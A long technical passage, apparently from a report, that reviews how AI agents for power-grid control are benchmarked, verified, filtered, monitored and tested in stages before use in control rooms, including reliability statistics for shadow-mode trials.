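The AlphaZero-style agent simulates sequences of actions before it chooses one. A simple reward based only on whether the grid survived worked better than rewards that combined several goals. The agent also learned fastest when its only input was the loading of each line. It outperformed earlier types of agent but needed about 40 million training steps, compared with about 100,000 for the best of them.

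Zetto and colleagues conclude that their agent effectively solves this benchmark. That is fair for the 14-bus grid, although the figures probably overstate every agent's performance, because they are peaks reached during training, averaged over four training runs for the top three agents. But operators have to do more than keep the grid running. An agent can survive a month while breaking the N-1 rule on most days, as long as no further failure happens to occur. A reward that counts only survival gives it no incentive to keep a margin or to choose the cheaper of two remedies.

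Results on larger grids remain harder to judge. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes dividing the work among several agents so that the method can scale. For tests on the full 118-bus grid, *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still uses an adapted version of a competition-winning agent from 2023 as the agent to beat, and describes it as strong but highly specialised for that grid. Such an agent can be of little use to a company whose network changes every year.

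Researchers have also started to connect language models to these agents. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists a system that combines language models with a reinforcement-learning agent trained under safety constraints. By contrast, Argonne National Laboratory presents GridMind, described earlier, as a "reasoning partner for grid operators", a different job from running a grid alone.

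The failure-repair agent by Rojas and colleagues dealt with separate cases, whereas a Grid2Op agent manages a grid for up to 28 days, and its earlier decisions affect the conditions it faces later. To compare the two kinds of system, researchers would have to give them the same grid, faults and time for each decision. They would also have to test the language model on new faults, because published test grids and their solutions may be in its training data.

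### When many companies use AI

In all these experiments, one agent or one team of agents controls the whole grid. Real grids have many independent decision-makers, and their AI systems could interfere with each other. Suppose two neighbouring companies each have an aid that finds 100 MW of spare capacity on the same connecting line. If both companies reroute 100 MW onto it at once, they overload the line, although each recommendation was sound by itself.

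RAND, an American research organisation, reports in a popular account that the performance of a simulated grid began to slip as more grid operators gained AI. The underlying working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), models these operators as companies that run power stations and companies that buy power for groups of consumers, not as control rooms.

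In the model, these players take turns to change how much power they produce or consume. Each one picks an action at random, but better actions are more likely:

P(*a*) = exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(*T* · *u*(*b*))

P(*a*) is the probability of action *a*, and *u*(*a*) is its benefit to the player. The sum covers every action *b* the player can consider. A higher *T* makes the player choose the best action more consistently. Players with AI could consider every possible action, while those without it could consider only small changes to their current action.

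A player with more options is more likely to pick a bad one. Suppose *T* is 1, the best action has a benefit of 10 and every other action has a benefit of 0. A player with 100 bad options would choose one of them about 4.5 times in 1,000 turns, and a player with five would do so about 0.2 times. The bad choices in the longer list can also be much larger, so the other players may not be able to compensate for them.

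The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each number. The combined benefit rose steadily towards its maximum, near zero on the model's scale, when few players had AI. It rose faster when more players had AI, but a growing number of runs then dropped towards a poor and stable state at about −4.5 million.

The researchers also modelled AI in three other ways: as faster decisions, more reliable communication and a stronger preference for the best action. None of these caused the slip. The slip disappeared when AI players could make only small changes, but the grid then settled at about −970,000, well below the roughly −15,000 it reached with few unrestricted AI players. Limiting the options made the grid more stable but less efficient. Zetto and colleagues found a similar drawback on the 14-bus grid, where an agent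 with 82 possible actions did worse than one with 203 because the shorter list left out some useful remedies.

The RAND result is weak evidence about AI in dispatching. The paper is not peer-reviewed, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. In that earlier model, every player could already consider all actions, so the players "with AI" are the original ones. The model does not represent overloaded lines or failures that spread. According to the popular account, operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. However, players in the model do not interpret anything, and those without AI helped keep the grid stable. Tapia and colleagues themselves call for tests with other algorithms before anyone draws firm conclusions.

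The study raises a question that the competitions leave out, which is how one company's aid would interact with the aid on a neighbouring grid. A company could test its aid thoroughly on its own grid and still not know this. Researchers could use Grid2Op to help answer the question by dividing one simulated grid between two separately trained agents that could not see each other's plans.

### What a simulated grid leaves out

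An agent has better information about a simulated grid than it would have about a real one. In the 2021 competition, future conditions were uncertain, but the agent received the complete state of the network at every step and tried its actions on a copy that followed the same physics as the grid itself. In a control room, a measurement may be late or missing and a line rating may be wrong. Researchers could test how much such rating errors matter by giving the agent's copy slightly wrong ratings and measuring how much sooner the simulated grid fails.

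The time scale of a simulation also limits what it can test. A simulator that calculates one steady pattern of power flows every five minutes cannot reproduce the Iberian blackout, in which the decisive disconnections took less than half a minute. An agent with a perfect record in Grid2Op may therefore be good at relieving overloads but unable to handle fast voltage rises. Li and colleagues used a different kind of simulation, which follows the generators for 20 seconds after a fault, but their agent does not deal with overloads that build up over an hour.

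The simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. The opponent in the 2021 competition disconnected one line at a time, chosen from a list of ten, for two to eight hours. In August 2003, three lines in Ohio failed within 37 minutes while the alarm software was down. A storm can damage several lines and cut wind output at the same time.

The number of possible actions grows much faster than the grid. Zetto and colleagues chose 14 buses so that they could run many experiments, and they note that real transmission networks have thousands. Their agent had 203 possible actions, while agents in the 2021 competition had more than 70,000 on a grid about a third the size of the 118-bus one. A method that searches through sequences of actions could examine only a tiny share of those sequences on a national grid, so a result on 14 buses does not show that the same search would find good remedies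 at that scale.

Tests on simulated grids leave out human operators almost entirely. An attention budget recovers at a fixed rate and does not account for misread alarms or shift changes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) points out that operators must also be able to audit a program's recommendations, which a survival score does not measure. Only trials with people, like those in the previous section, can show whether operators understand the advice and act on it in time.

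Most tests have been too short to establish the reliability that a grid needs. Even if an agent survived all 24 weeks of the 2021 competition, its true failure rate could be as high as 12 percent a week, or about six blackouts a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that an agent fails less than once in ten years, researchers would need about 1,560 independent weeks without a failure. A simulator can easily supply that many weeks, but the result would hold only for the kinds of weeks it can generate.

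## Can a recommendation be checked before it is carried out?

An engineer can check a single recommendation without knowing how often the program behind it fails. In the security check, the engineer tries the action on a model of the grid, using software that control rooms already have. The result applies to the modelled grid, so it is only as reliable as the measurements, ratings and list of possible failures used in the model.

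### The security check, step by step

1. The software takes the latest estimate of the grid's state, including its layout, generation, demand and ratings.
2. It applies the proposed action to this model, for example by lowering the output of one power station and raising that of another.
3. It solves the power flow, which means finding the voltages at which the power entering every bus equals the power leaving it. The flow on each line follows from these voltages.
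4. It compares every flow, voltage and generator output with its limit.
5. It removes one element, such as a line, solves the power flow again and repeats the comparison. It then restores that element and removes the next, until it reaches the end of the list.

In step 3, the software may find no voltages that satisfy the equations. The grid may then be unable to hold the proposed state, so the action should fail the check. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) trains a reinforcement-learning agent for local distribution grids and gives a case with no solution a thousand times the penalty weight of an ordinary breach. The DC power flow, a simplified calculation, is always easy to solve because it ignores voltage and reactive power. It would therefore pass an action that overloads no line but pushes the voltage out of range.

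In the three-line example, an AI aid proposes cutting the transfer on the two overloaded lines, each rated at 500 MW, by 100 MW. The check gives these flows on each line still in service:

| Situation | No action | Cut of 100 MW | Cut of 600 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lines in service | 550 MW | 500 MW | 250 MW |
| One of them trips | 1,100 MW | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |

The proposal passes the first test with no margin but fails the second. Only the 600 MW cut, which reduces the transfer to 500 MW, passes both.

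The 100 MW cut also fails if a power station near the city trips. If plants in the windy region then replace 50 MW of its output, each line carries 525 MW.

### What should the operator see?

The operator could reject a useful action if the screen displays only "failed". The grid already breaks the N-1 rule before the cut, and the cut ends the existing overload and slightly reduces the flow after a further trip. Displaying only "passed" would be worse, because the operator might take no further action and leave the grid one failure away from a severe overload.

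A program that chooses among actions needs a rule for cases where no action passes every outage test. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates its ten most promising actions, with no outage and with each single outage, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action leads to an overload after some outage, the agent compares them using only the results without outages. This is a sensible way to choose, but the operator has to know that the agent has dropped the stricter test.

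For the 100 MW cut, the operator should see:

- the present flow on each line and the flow after the cut, with the ratings;
- the worst single failure and the flow that would follow it;
- the further cut of 500 MW that would satisfy the N-1 rule, and how quickly power stations could deliver it;
- the remaining margin, which is so small that another 10 MW of wind power would overload both lines again;
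- the age of the measurements and any failures that the check left out.

The failures that a security check omits can be the most important ones. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* excludes one line because losing it always starts a cascade within three time steps. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, exclude two lines of a 14-bus grid because the grid cannot meet the N-1 rule if either fails. Researchers need such exclusions to have any secure states to study. In a control room, however, a grid labelled "N-1 secure" on this basis would still not survive the loss of an excluded line.

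### Filters that change an unsafe action

A security check can reject an action, while a safety filter also replaces it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a simple filter that simulates each switching action one step ahead. If a line would exceed 98 percent of its limit in the simulation, the filter replaces the action with one that leaves the grid unchanged.

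The same rule would backfire on the two overloaded lines. A cut of 100 MW brings them to 100 percent of their ratings, so the filter would block the cut and leave the lines at 110 percent. A filter therefore also has to test doing nothing and compare the result with that of the action it would block.

Other filters look for the nearest safe action:

minimise the distance between *u* and *u*ₐᵢ, subject to the power-flow equations and all limits, now and after each listed failure

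Here *u*ₐᵢ is the program's proposal and *u* is the action the filter allows. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used this kind of calculation to turn insecure generation patterns into secure training examples. In the three-line case, the nearest safe action is a cut of 600 MW if the filter enforces the N-1 rule. If it enforces only the present limits, it allows the original 100 MW cut.

"Nearest" also depends on how the designer measures distance. The extra 500 MW could come from one power station or from five that contribute 100 MW each. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis measure distance by the largest change to any one input, which makes the five-station option nearer. If the designer adds up all the changes instead, the two options are equally near. An operator might prefer the single station because it takes one telephone call, so the screen should display the original proposal, the replacement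 and any equally good alternatives.

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes a program that corrects its own proposals. A neural network makes a first proposal, and a repair layer changes it so that it satisfies the constraints. Because training includes the repair layer, the network can learn to make proposals that are still good after the repair.

Penalising breaches during training is a weaker form of protection. Zhang's agent still breached some limits, and the penalties affected which ones. When Zhang raised the weight on voltage relative to line loading from 0.75 to 2, voltage violations fell by about two thirds, but the average loading violation rose from 3.2 to 9.1 percentage points. The loading results varied widely, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

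### When the filter's model is wrong

If the model still lists the tripped line as in service, then after the 100 MW cut it shows 1,000 MW on three lines, or 333 MW each. If one failed, the other two would carry 500 MW each. The proposal therefore passes both tests, and the filter leaves it unchanged. On the real grid only two lines remain, so another trip would put all 1,000 MW on the last line.

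Engineers can detect this error by comparing the model with the meters before the check. The model predicts 367 MW per line before the cut, while the meters on the two working lines read 550 MW. A wrong rating is harder to find because it does not change the calculated flow, so someone has to compare the database with the equipment itself.

Some filters save time by replacing part of the power-flow calculation with a learned estimate. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, a neural network predicts the risk of overload after each action and narrows the list of candidates. The paper lists better predictions on larger grids, such as the 118-bus one, as future work. A good action wrongly rated as risky may never reach the final check, but a full power-flow calculation can still reject a bad action rated as safe. Learned estimates are therefore safer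 for choosing what to check first than for deciding what may go ahead.

### Searching for a neural network's mistakes

Fully checking ten proposed actions on a grid with 1,000 elements requires 10,010 power-flow calculations, because each action needs one with everything in service and one for the failure of each element. A neural network trained on the results can classify a state as secure or insecure much faster. On their 14-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis needed 0.22 seconds on average to calculate the power flows and stability for all failures, while the neural network needed 0.00007 seconds.

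In a harder test on a 162-bus grid, the network classified 609 of 13,944 insecure states as secure, or about 4 percent. On the 14-bus grid its accuracy was 99.8 percent, but a program that labelled every state insecure would have scored 99.0 percent, because so few states were secure.

Formal verification searches for such mistakes throughout a range of states instead of only in a test set. Suppose a neural network judges whether the two remaining lines meet the N-1 rule at a given transfer. Every transfer above 500 MW is insecure. Engineers could test the network at 550 MW, 600 MW and so on up to 1,100 MW and get the right answer every time, even though it classifies 520 MW as secure. A verifier instead solves this problem:

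minimise *y*insecure(*x*) − *y*secure(*x*), for all transfers *x* from 501 to 1,100 MW

The network gives each class a score *y* and chooses the class with the higher score. The solver finds the smallest difference between the insecure score and the secure score, calculated as insecure minus secure, over the range of transfers. If this difference is above zero, engineers have a guarantee that the network classifies every transfer in the range as insecure. If it is below zero, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a transfer that the network classifies as secure, such as 520 MW.

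On a real grid, *x* contains many quantities, and engineers usually do not know in advance whether every state is secure. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore start from a state whose security is known and search within a set distance of it. If the neural network's classification changes, they run a conventional calculation at the point where it changes to determine whether the neural network made a mistake or the grid really became insecure.

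Their method gives an exact answer because it includes the neural network in the optimisation. Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A yes-or-no variable for each neuron represents which case applies. A network with 150 neurons has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of these variables, so the solver calculates bounds that let it discard large groups of combinations at once.

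On a 9-bus grid, the search around a sample state took 5.5 seconds on average. After the researchers set 80 percent of the neural network's connections to zero and retrained it, the search took 0.3 seconds. On the 162-bus grid, the search using a larger neural network with all its connections had produced no answer after 50 minutes. With the sparse version, it took 22 to 30 seconds, depending on how the solver calculated its bounds.

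For the 162-bus grid, the neural network's boundary for the secure region was close to the true one but slightly unsafe. The true secure region began when at least one generator or wind farm reached 66.2 percent of its range, but the network first classified a state as secure at 65.2 percent.

Counterexamples can also improve a network. On the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 of them to the training data, and accuracy on new cases rose from 97.8 to 99.5 percent.

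### Larger grids and faster verifiers

Newer verifiers begin with an approximation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes one that encloses the neural network's output between linear bounds over a whole region of inputs. If the lower bound is above zero, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on the smaller pieces, where the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

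If time runs out before the search is complete, the result is "unknown", as *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains. A grid company should treat this like a failed proof, because it gives no reason to rely on the network, even though it does not show that the network is unsafe.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies this verifier to neural networks that recommend an operating state rather than classify one. The networks use the demand at each bus to predict a low-cost pattern of generation and voltages. The paper also includes the verifier's simpler bounds in training, so that the networks learn to reduce their worst possible breach as well as their average error.

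On the largest grid, which had 793 buses, a conventionally trained network breached the voltage limits by at most 0.01 times the nominal voltage in 5,000 test cases. But over the full range of inputs, the verifier could prove only that the breach never exceeded 53 times the nominal voltage. With the new training, this upper bound fell to 0.35, and the largest breach in the test cases was 0.05.

The reduction is large, but a possible breach of 0.35 is still much too high for a control room, because the permitted range for 300 to 400 kV lines in continental Europe is only 0.15 wide. The true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35, because the calculation overestimates what it cannot resolve in time. The result was better on a 57-bus grid, where the verifier proved that the network's solutions never overload a line.

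The new training took 28 hours instead of 20 on the 793-bus grid, and the predicted state matched the demand at individual buses less closely. A network can therefore improve at keeping voltages within their limits while becoming less accurate at supplying each customer with the right amount of power.

Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, tested neural networks that choose which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, a problem that takes an optimiser more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid. They searched for conditions in which these choices would disconnect the most demand, rather than seeking a guarantee. On a 24-bus grid, they found cases that disconnected 2.6 to 3.6 times as much demand as the worst of 100 random tests.

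The search gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, so worse cases may exist. A bad case can give engineers a reason to reject a network, but finding none would not prove the network is safe.

| Work | Grid | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 9 buses | 0.3 to 5.5 seconds on average | Guarantee or counterexample |
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 buses | 22 to 30 seconds; no answer after 50 minutes with all connections | Guarantee or counterexample |
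| Chevalier and colleagues | 14 to 118 buses | About 1 to 31 seconds | Bad case, but no guarantee |
| Giraud and colleagues | 57 and 118 buses | Limit of 100 seconds | Ceiling on the worst breach |
| Giraud and colleagues | 300 and 793 buses | Limit of 300 seconds | Ceiling on the worst breach |

These times come from different computers and different questions, so they do not measure progress directly. The 2026 work on verifiers describes general tools, and no run times for larger transmission grids seem to have been published that year. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) notes that the computation needed for formal verification grows considerably with the size of the system. It therefore verifies small systems formally and only samples cases on medium-sized ones. It argues that sampling makes validity on the medium-sized systems almost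 certain, though this is an inference rather than a proof.

Ordinary tests can cover much larger grids. *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned emergency control in 56,000 scenarios on an artificial Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses. The control did better than the existing rules in 99.7 percent of the scenarios and disconnected 26 percent less demand on average. It did not do better in the other 0.3 percent, about 170 scenarios, and the test gives no limit on how badly it could perform in a scenario outside the 56,000.

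### What a proof covers

A formal guarantee applies to a stated property of a particular neural network, within a given grid model and a bounded range of inputs. Each of these conditions can exclude something an operator cares about.

Giraud and colleagues' property covers generator limits, voltages and line flows with everything in service, but not the N-1 rule. A neural network could therefore be proven to satisfy the property and still recommend 500 MW on each of the two remaining lines. The proof also covers only demand between 60 and 100 percent of nominal, on a grid with a fixed layout. When one of the three lines trips, the layout changes and the proof no longer applies. Engineers would need a new proof for each layout, or a neural network that takes the layout as an input.

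A proof that a neural network's answers are safe does not correct wrong measurements. If a meter reports too little demand, the network may give an answer that is safe for the reported state but unsafe for the real grid. Engineers can allow for small errors by proving that the answer is safe for every state within the meter's margin of error, but this does not cover a meter stuck at an old value.

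Most of these calculations also compare steady states. A shift of 600 MW may stay within every limit once it is complete, but the power stations may need 20 minutes to complete it when the lines overheat in ten. Giraud and colleagues plan to add limits on how fast generators can change their output. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis included stability after small disturbances on their 14-bus grid, but this does not cover a large disturbance such as the cascade of disconnections in Spain.

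The proof also does not cover the operator's response. Chevalier and colleagues calculate how much demand the grid would lose if the control room then adjusted the generators in the best possible way. An operator busy with another alarm may adjust them late or only in part, and more customers would lose power than the calculation predicts.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

A program can also monitor whether the present state resembles its training data. Zhang does this with several neural networks that each predict the future cost of the agent's proposed action. In familiar states they should largely agree. In unfamiliar ones, nothing in the training data has forced them to the same answer, so their predictions spread out:

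disagreement = average of (distance between each prediction and the mean prediction)²

Suppose five networks predict costs of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. Their disagreement is 0.4. If they predict 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18, the mean is still 10, but the disagreement is 35.6. (Zhang's networks predict a whole range of possible costs, so the real calculation compares ranges instead of single numbers.)

This distinguishes ignorance from ordinary chance. On a gusty day, all five networks may predict that the cost could be anywhere between 5 and 15. The outcome is then uncertain even though the situation is familiar.

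To set the alarm threshold, Zhang collects separate test states in which the agent did clearly worse than a reference program. The designer decides what share of these states the alarm may miss. If that share is 5 percent, the designer sets the threshold just low enough to catch 95 percent of them. This limit applies only to the collected states, and the alarm could have a different miss rate for a new kind of fault.

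A lower threshold catches more abnormal states but also causes more false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such detectors outside the power sector, measures the share of ordinary states that trigger an alarm when the detector catches 95 percent of abnormal ones. If that share is also near 95 percent, the alarm is useless. In its tests, several common detectors performed weakly by this measure, and even the best detector for each of the hardest kinds of anomaly had a high error rate.

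Even a low false-alarm rate can burden operators when unfamiliar states are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 five-minute steps is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95 percent of these but raises an alarm in 5 percent of ordinary steps. Operators would get about 14 false alarms a day and a real one roughly every four days. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms can teach operators to disregard alerts. A grid company would need to measure the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate on its own records before connecting it to an alarm.

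Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. Zhang's training method rewards them for giving different predictions, which reduces this risk but cannot correct an error in the simulator that produced the data.

When the alarm goes off, Zhang's system hands control to an optimisation program that finds the cheapest action within the modelled limits. Unusual demand patterns affect this program less because it uses the grid's equations instead of past examples. If someone has tampered with the measurements, however, both programs can be wrong, and the operator needs another source of information before ordering either recommended action.

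## How is a whole system tested before and after it enters a control room?

A power-flow calculation can reveal a single bad recommendation, but it tests only one part of the system. A sound recommendation can still arrive too late, identify a substation by a number that operators do not use, or disappear from the screen during a flood of alarms. A grid company therefore has to test the program, its data, the screens and the operators together. It can do this in stages, each exposing the grid to slightly more risk.

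### Six stages

| Stage | What it can reveal | What should stop or reverse progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Crashes, slow answers, wrong units, broken links to other software | Any failure that engineers cannot explain |
| Replay of past events | Whether the program recognises real faults from the data available at the time | A missed danger, or more false alarms on ordinary days than operators can handle |
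| Exercises on a training simulator | How operators use the advice, including wrong advice | Operators do worse with the system than without it, or cannot override it in time |
| Shadow mode | How the program copes with live data, including late and missing measurements | A dangerous recommendation, or long periods without an answer |
| Advice only | Effects on real decisions, workload and habits over months | Operators accept bad advice or stop checking it |
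| Limited automatic action | Whether the machine keeps to its permitted actions and hands back control | An action outside the list, or an override that fails |

In shadow mode, the last stage at which a wrong recommendation does no harm, a new system runs on live data but its output has no effect on the grid.

The company should write down its stopping rules before each stage begins. Otherwise, after two years of work, a manager could dismiss a dangerous recommendation as a special case. Some results should stop progress however good the average is, for example a recommendation that passed the security check but would have overloaded a real line.

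### Software tests and replays

Chinese engineers had a platform for testing dispatching software well before the current interest in AI. *Test and Verification Technology for Smart Grid Dispatching and Control Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes checks of source code, functions, performance, compatibility, stability and safety. It also covers closed-loop tests, in which the software controls a simulated grid and its commands change the measurements it receives next. The "avalanche" tests presumably imitate the burst of alarms and changed measurements after a major fault. A decision aid needs this kind of test too, because a program that responds within a second on a quiet day may take a minute when thousands of alarms arrive at once.

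State Grid's company in Zhejiang province has gone further and copied its dispatching systems. *Design and Application of a Full-Service Simulation System for Dispatching Automation* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copy runs the same programs, settings and operating systems as the control room. Data reach it through a single relay server, so testers never connect directly to the live system. Tests of several upgrades before installation found more than 30 potential problems, which engineers then fixed. The time needed to verify a new function fell by nearly half.

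These are the company's own claims. You and colleagues do not report how serious the problems were or how many others appeared only after installation, which would measure the tests better. A shorter verification could be more efficient or just less thorough. They also describe the simulation as 100 percent consistent with the production system, but an exact copy of the software can still contain a wrong line rating.

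Language models need repeated tests because their answers vary, so Mylonas and colleagues gave their main model each task five times. A success rate on the Greek grid does not carry over to a grid with different equipment and procedures, so another grid company would need to repeat the evaluation with its own network model. It could do this using the code, tasks and test software that Mylonas and colleagues have published.

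In a replay, the program receives recorded measurements in the order they reached the control room. Engineers have to keep the event out of the training data, or the program may only be reproducing an answer from training. They also have to keep information that became available later out of the replay. An inquiry's corrected record of 14 August 2003, for example, would include line failures that FirstEnergy's operators did not know about that afternoon.

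A recording stops being valid once the program chooses a different action from the operator's. Suppose the operator cut the transfer on the two overloaded lines by 100 MW, while the program would have cut it by 600 MW. The later measurements come from a grid with the smaller cut, so a simulator has to calculate what would have happened after the larger one. You et al. checked a reinforcement-learning agent's decisions against replays of faults, but they give no results.

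The replays should also include many ordinary days, to show how often the program raises false alarms. A program that predicted a blackout every morning would have been right in Spain on 28 April 2025, but its earlier false alarms would already have led operators to ignore it.

### Tests with operators and live data

A training simulator is the place to run the comparisons discussed earlier, in which operators solve similar problems with and without an aid and sometimes receive wrong advice. The Zhejiang system already has much of the equipment for this. More than 300 people have attended four training courses on it, and it records what they do. The company reports that satisfaction with the training rose by nearly 20 percent. This does not show that the participants handle faults better, but the company could use the same courses to test this.

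Shadow mode tests the program on real data, with all its irregularities. A program that runs every five minutes produces about 105,000 results a year, so engineers soon learn how often measurements are missing or an answer arrives after the grid has changed. Operators should not see the results at this stage, because the advice could influence their decisions and engineers could then no longer compare the program with an operator working alone.

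In shadow mode, nobody carries out the program's recommendations, so engineers cannot observe their effects. If the operator shifts generation and the program would have rerouted power, engineers can simulate the rerouting on a saved snapshot of the grid, but they cannot find out whether a switch would have jammed. The program is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the operator, so an experienced dispatcher from another shift could judge both actions without knowing which one came from the program.

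The program is also never tested on the results of its own choices. Five minutes later, it receives the grid that the operator's action produced, which may be easier to manage than the one the program's action would have produced.

Once operators receive advice, the company can measure its effect by switching the program on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. It should also record when operators refuse advice and why. If operators accept a recommendation mainly because the program made it, and engineers then retrain the program on that decision as an example of good dispatching, the program learns from its own advice. Engineers should therefore label decisions that operators made with advice on the screen and judge them by how the grid responded.

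Limited automatic action begins with a short list of permitted measures, such as shifting up to 100 MW between named power stations after a security check. The company also needs a limit on the total, because a program that shifts 100 MW every five minutes could move 1,200 MW in an hour, more than the entire load on the two lines in the example. And it needs a rule that returns control to the operator after a failed attempt.

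### How much do 40 emergencies prove?

Suppose a program handles *n* independent emergencies in shadow mode without an error. If it fails in a share *p* of all emergencies, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 40 emergencies, the result is about 7 percent. In general, it is roughly 3 divided by *n*. The last column of the table is based on an illustrative figure of 20 suitable emergencies a year in a control room.

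| Emergencies without an error | Failure rate could be as high as | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 7% | 2 |
| 100 | 3% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 emergencies without an error. Ten control rooms could together record that many in 15 years, but only if they all used the same version of the program and their grids were similar enough for their results to be combined.

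A program that fails in one emergency out of 20 still has a 13 percent chance of handling 40 emergencies without a failure. One failure among the 40 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 7 to about 11 percent.

Emergencies also tend to come in groups. A storm may trip five lines in an evening, and one wrong rating in the database may make the program's advice wrong for all five. If the 40 emergencies came in eight groups of five, and the program always succeeded or failed on a whole group, the company would have only eight independent results. The failure rate could then be as high as 31 percent.

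The total can also hide a lack of evidence about one kind of emergency. If 38 of the 40 were overloads and only two were voltage problems, the failure rate for voltage problems could be as high as 78 percent, even if the system handled both successfully.

Restarting the count after each error can also make a program look more reliable than it is. Suppose engineers change the program before each new attempt, but none of the changes helps. A program that fails in 5 percent of emergencies has about an even chance of handling 40 in a row without error at least once in five attempts. The company should therefore publish every attempt, including those that ended early.

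### What simulated emergencies can add

A simulator can produce 10,000 emergencies in the time a control room takes to see one. If the program handles all of them, its failure rate on emergencies of that kind is probably below 0.03 percent. The rate on the real grid also depends on the emergencies that the simulator cannot produce:

overall failure rate = (1 − *s*) · *p*sim + *s* · *p*new

Here *s* is the share of real emergencies that the simulator does not represent, *p*new is the program's failure rate in those emergencies, and *p*sim is its failure rate in the rest. If *s* is 2 percent and the program fails in half of the emergencies that the simulator does not represent, the overall failure rate is about 1 percent, ten times the target of 1 in 1,000. Testing the program on another million simulated emergencies would not lower this rate, because none of them would be of the kind that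 the simulator leaves out.

To estimate *s*, engineers have to compare the simulator with real events. Even if it accurately reproduces all 40 real emergencies, by the same formula as before it could still miss as many as 7 percent of emergencies in general. The shortage of real emergencies therefore limits what a company can learn from simulated ones.

Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. One realistic case in which the program unnecessarily disconnects a hospital is enough reason to stop, but 10,000 successes don't show how it will handle unfamiliar cases. Engineers can also save live snapshots from shadow mode and simulate the loss of a line in each, which tests the program with real demand, maintenance outages and measurement errors. But snapshots taken five minutes apart are nearly identical, so the roughly 105,000 taken in a year provide far fewer independent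 cases.

A company may be able to keep failures below 1 in 1,000 emergencies without proving that the program alone is that reliable. Suppose the program is wrong in at most 5 percent of emergencies and the security check misses at most 1 percent of its wrong recommendations. If the two failures are independent, a bad recommendation gets through in at most 1 in 2,000 emergencies. To support the 5 percent figure, the program must handle 59 emergencies without an error. To support the 1 percent figure, the check must catch all of 299 wrong recommendations, which engineers can create as needed.

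This test is much more practical, but it assumes that the program and the security check fail independently. If both read the same wrong rating, they fail together, and their failure rates cannot be multiplied. The 299 wrong recommendations must also resemble the program's actual mistakes, since a check may catch gross errors and miss subtle ones.

### What to repeat after an update

A test record applies only to the version that was tested. After a model gets through 40 emergencies without an error, engineers might retrain it on newer data, which could improve its wind forecasts but make its switching advice worse. The company can choose which tests to repeat based on what changed. Repeating every stage after every change would be safe but impractical, because a model that changes monthly would never complete two years in shadow mode.

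| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout on the screen | Software tests and a short exercise with operators |
| Corrected line rating | Software tests and any replay that used the old value |
| Model retrained on newer data | Software tests, replays and shadow mode; operator exercises if the advice changes noticeably |
| New line or substation | The same, with simulated faults on the new network |
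| Different language model | Every stage |
| Permission for another automatic action | Every stage for that action |

The old version can keep giving advice while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same data. If the two agree on 99.5 percent of a year's 105,000 results, engineers have about 525 disagreements to examine, far fewer cases than they would need to evaluate the new version from scratch. However, the comparison cannot find mistakes that both versions make, and a rare emergency may not occur during the parallel run.

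The company also has to control when updates happen. A supplier that hosts a language model in its cloud could replace it without being asked, leaving the control room with a model that operators and engineers have not tested. A contract should let the company keep the tested version, approve each replacement and return to the old version if the new one causes trouble.

Even without an update, an aid's performance can decline as the grid changes. If an aid makes 20 recommendations a month and its error rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, errors occur about every 50 days instead of every five months. Engineers could need most of a year to distinguish this from bad luck. They can get an earlier warning by running the aid on ordinary snapshots of the grid and checking its answers with a power-flow calculation, because they can do this without waiting for an emergency.

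### A verification system for a provincial grid

Guo and colleagues developed a system for testing hybrid human-machine decisions in emergencies. The tasks include bringing equipment back within its thermal limits and controlling frequency. The system covers grids as large as a Chinese province's, so it is much closer in scale to real dispatching than the 36-bus and 62-bus experiments.

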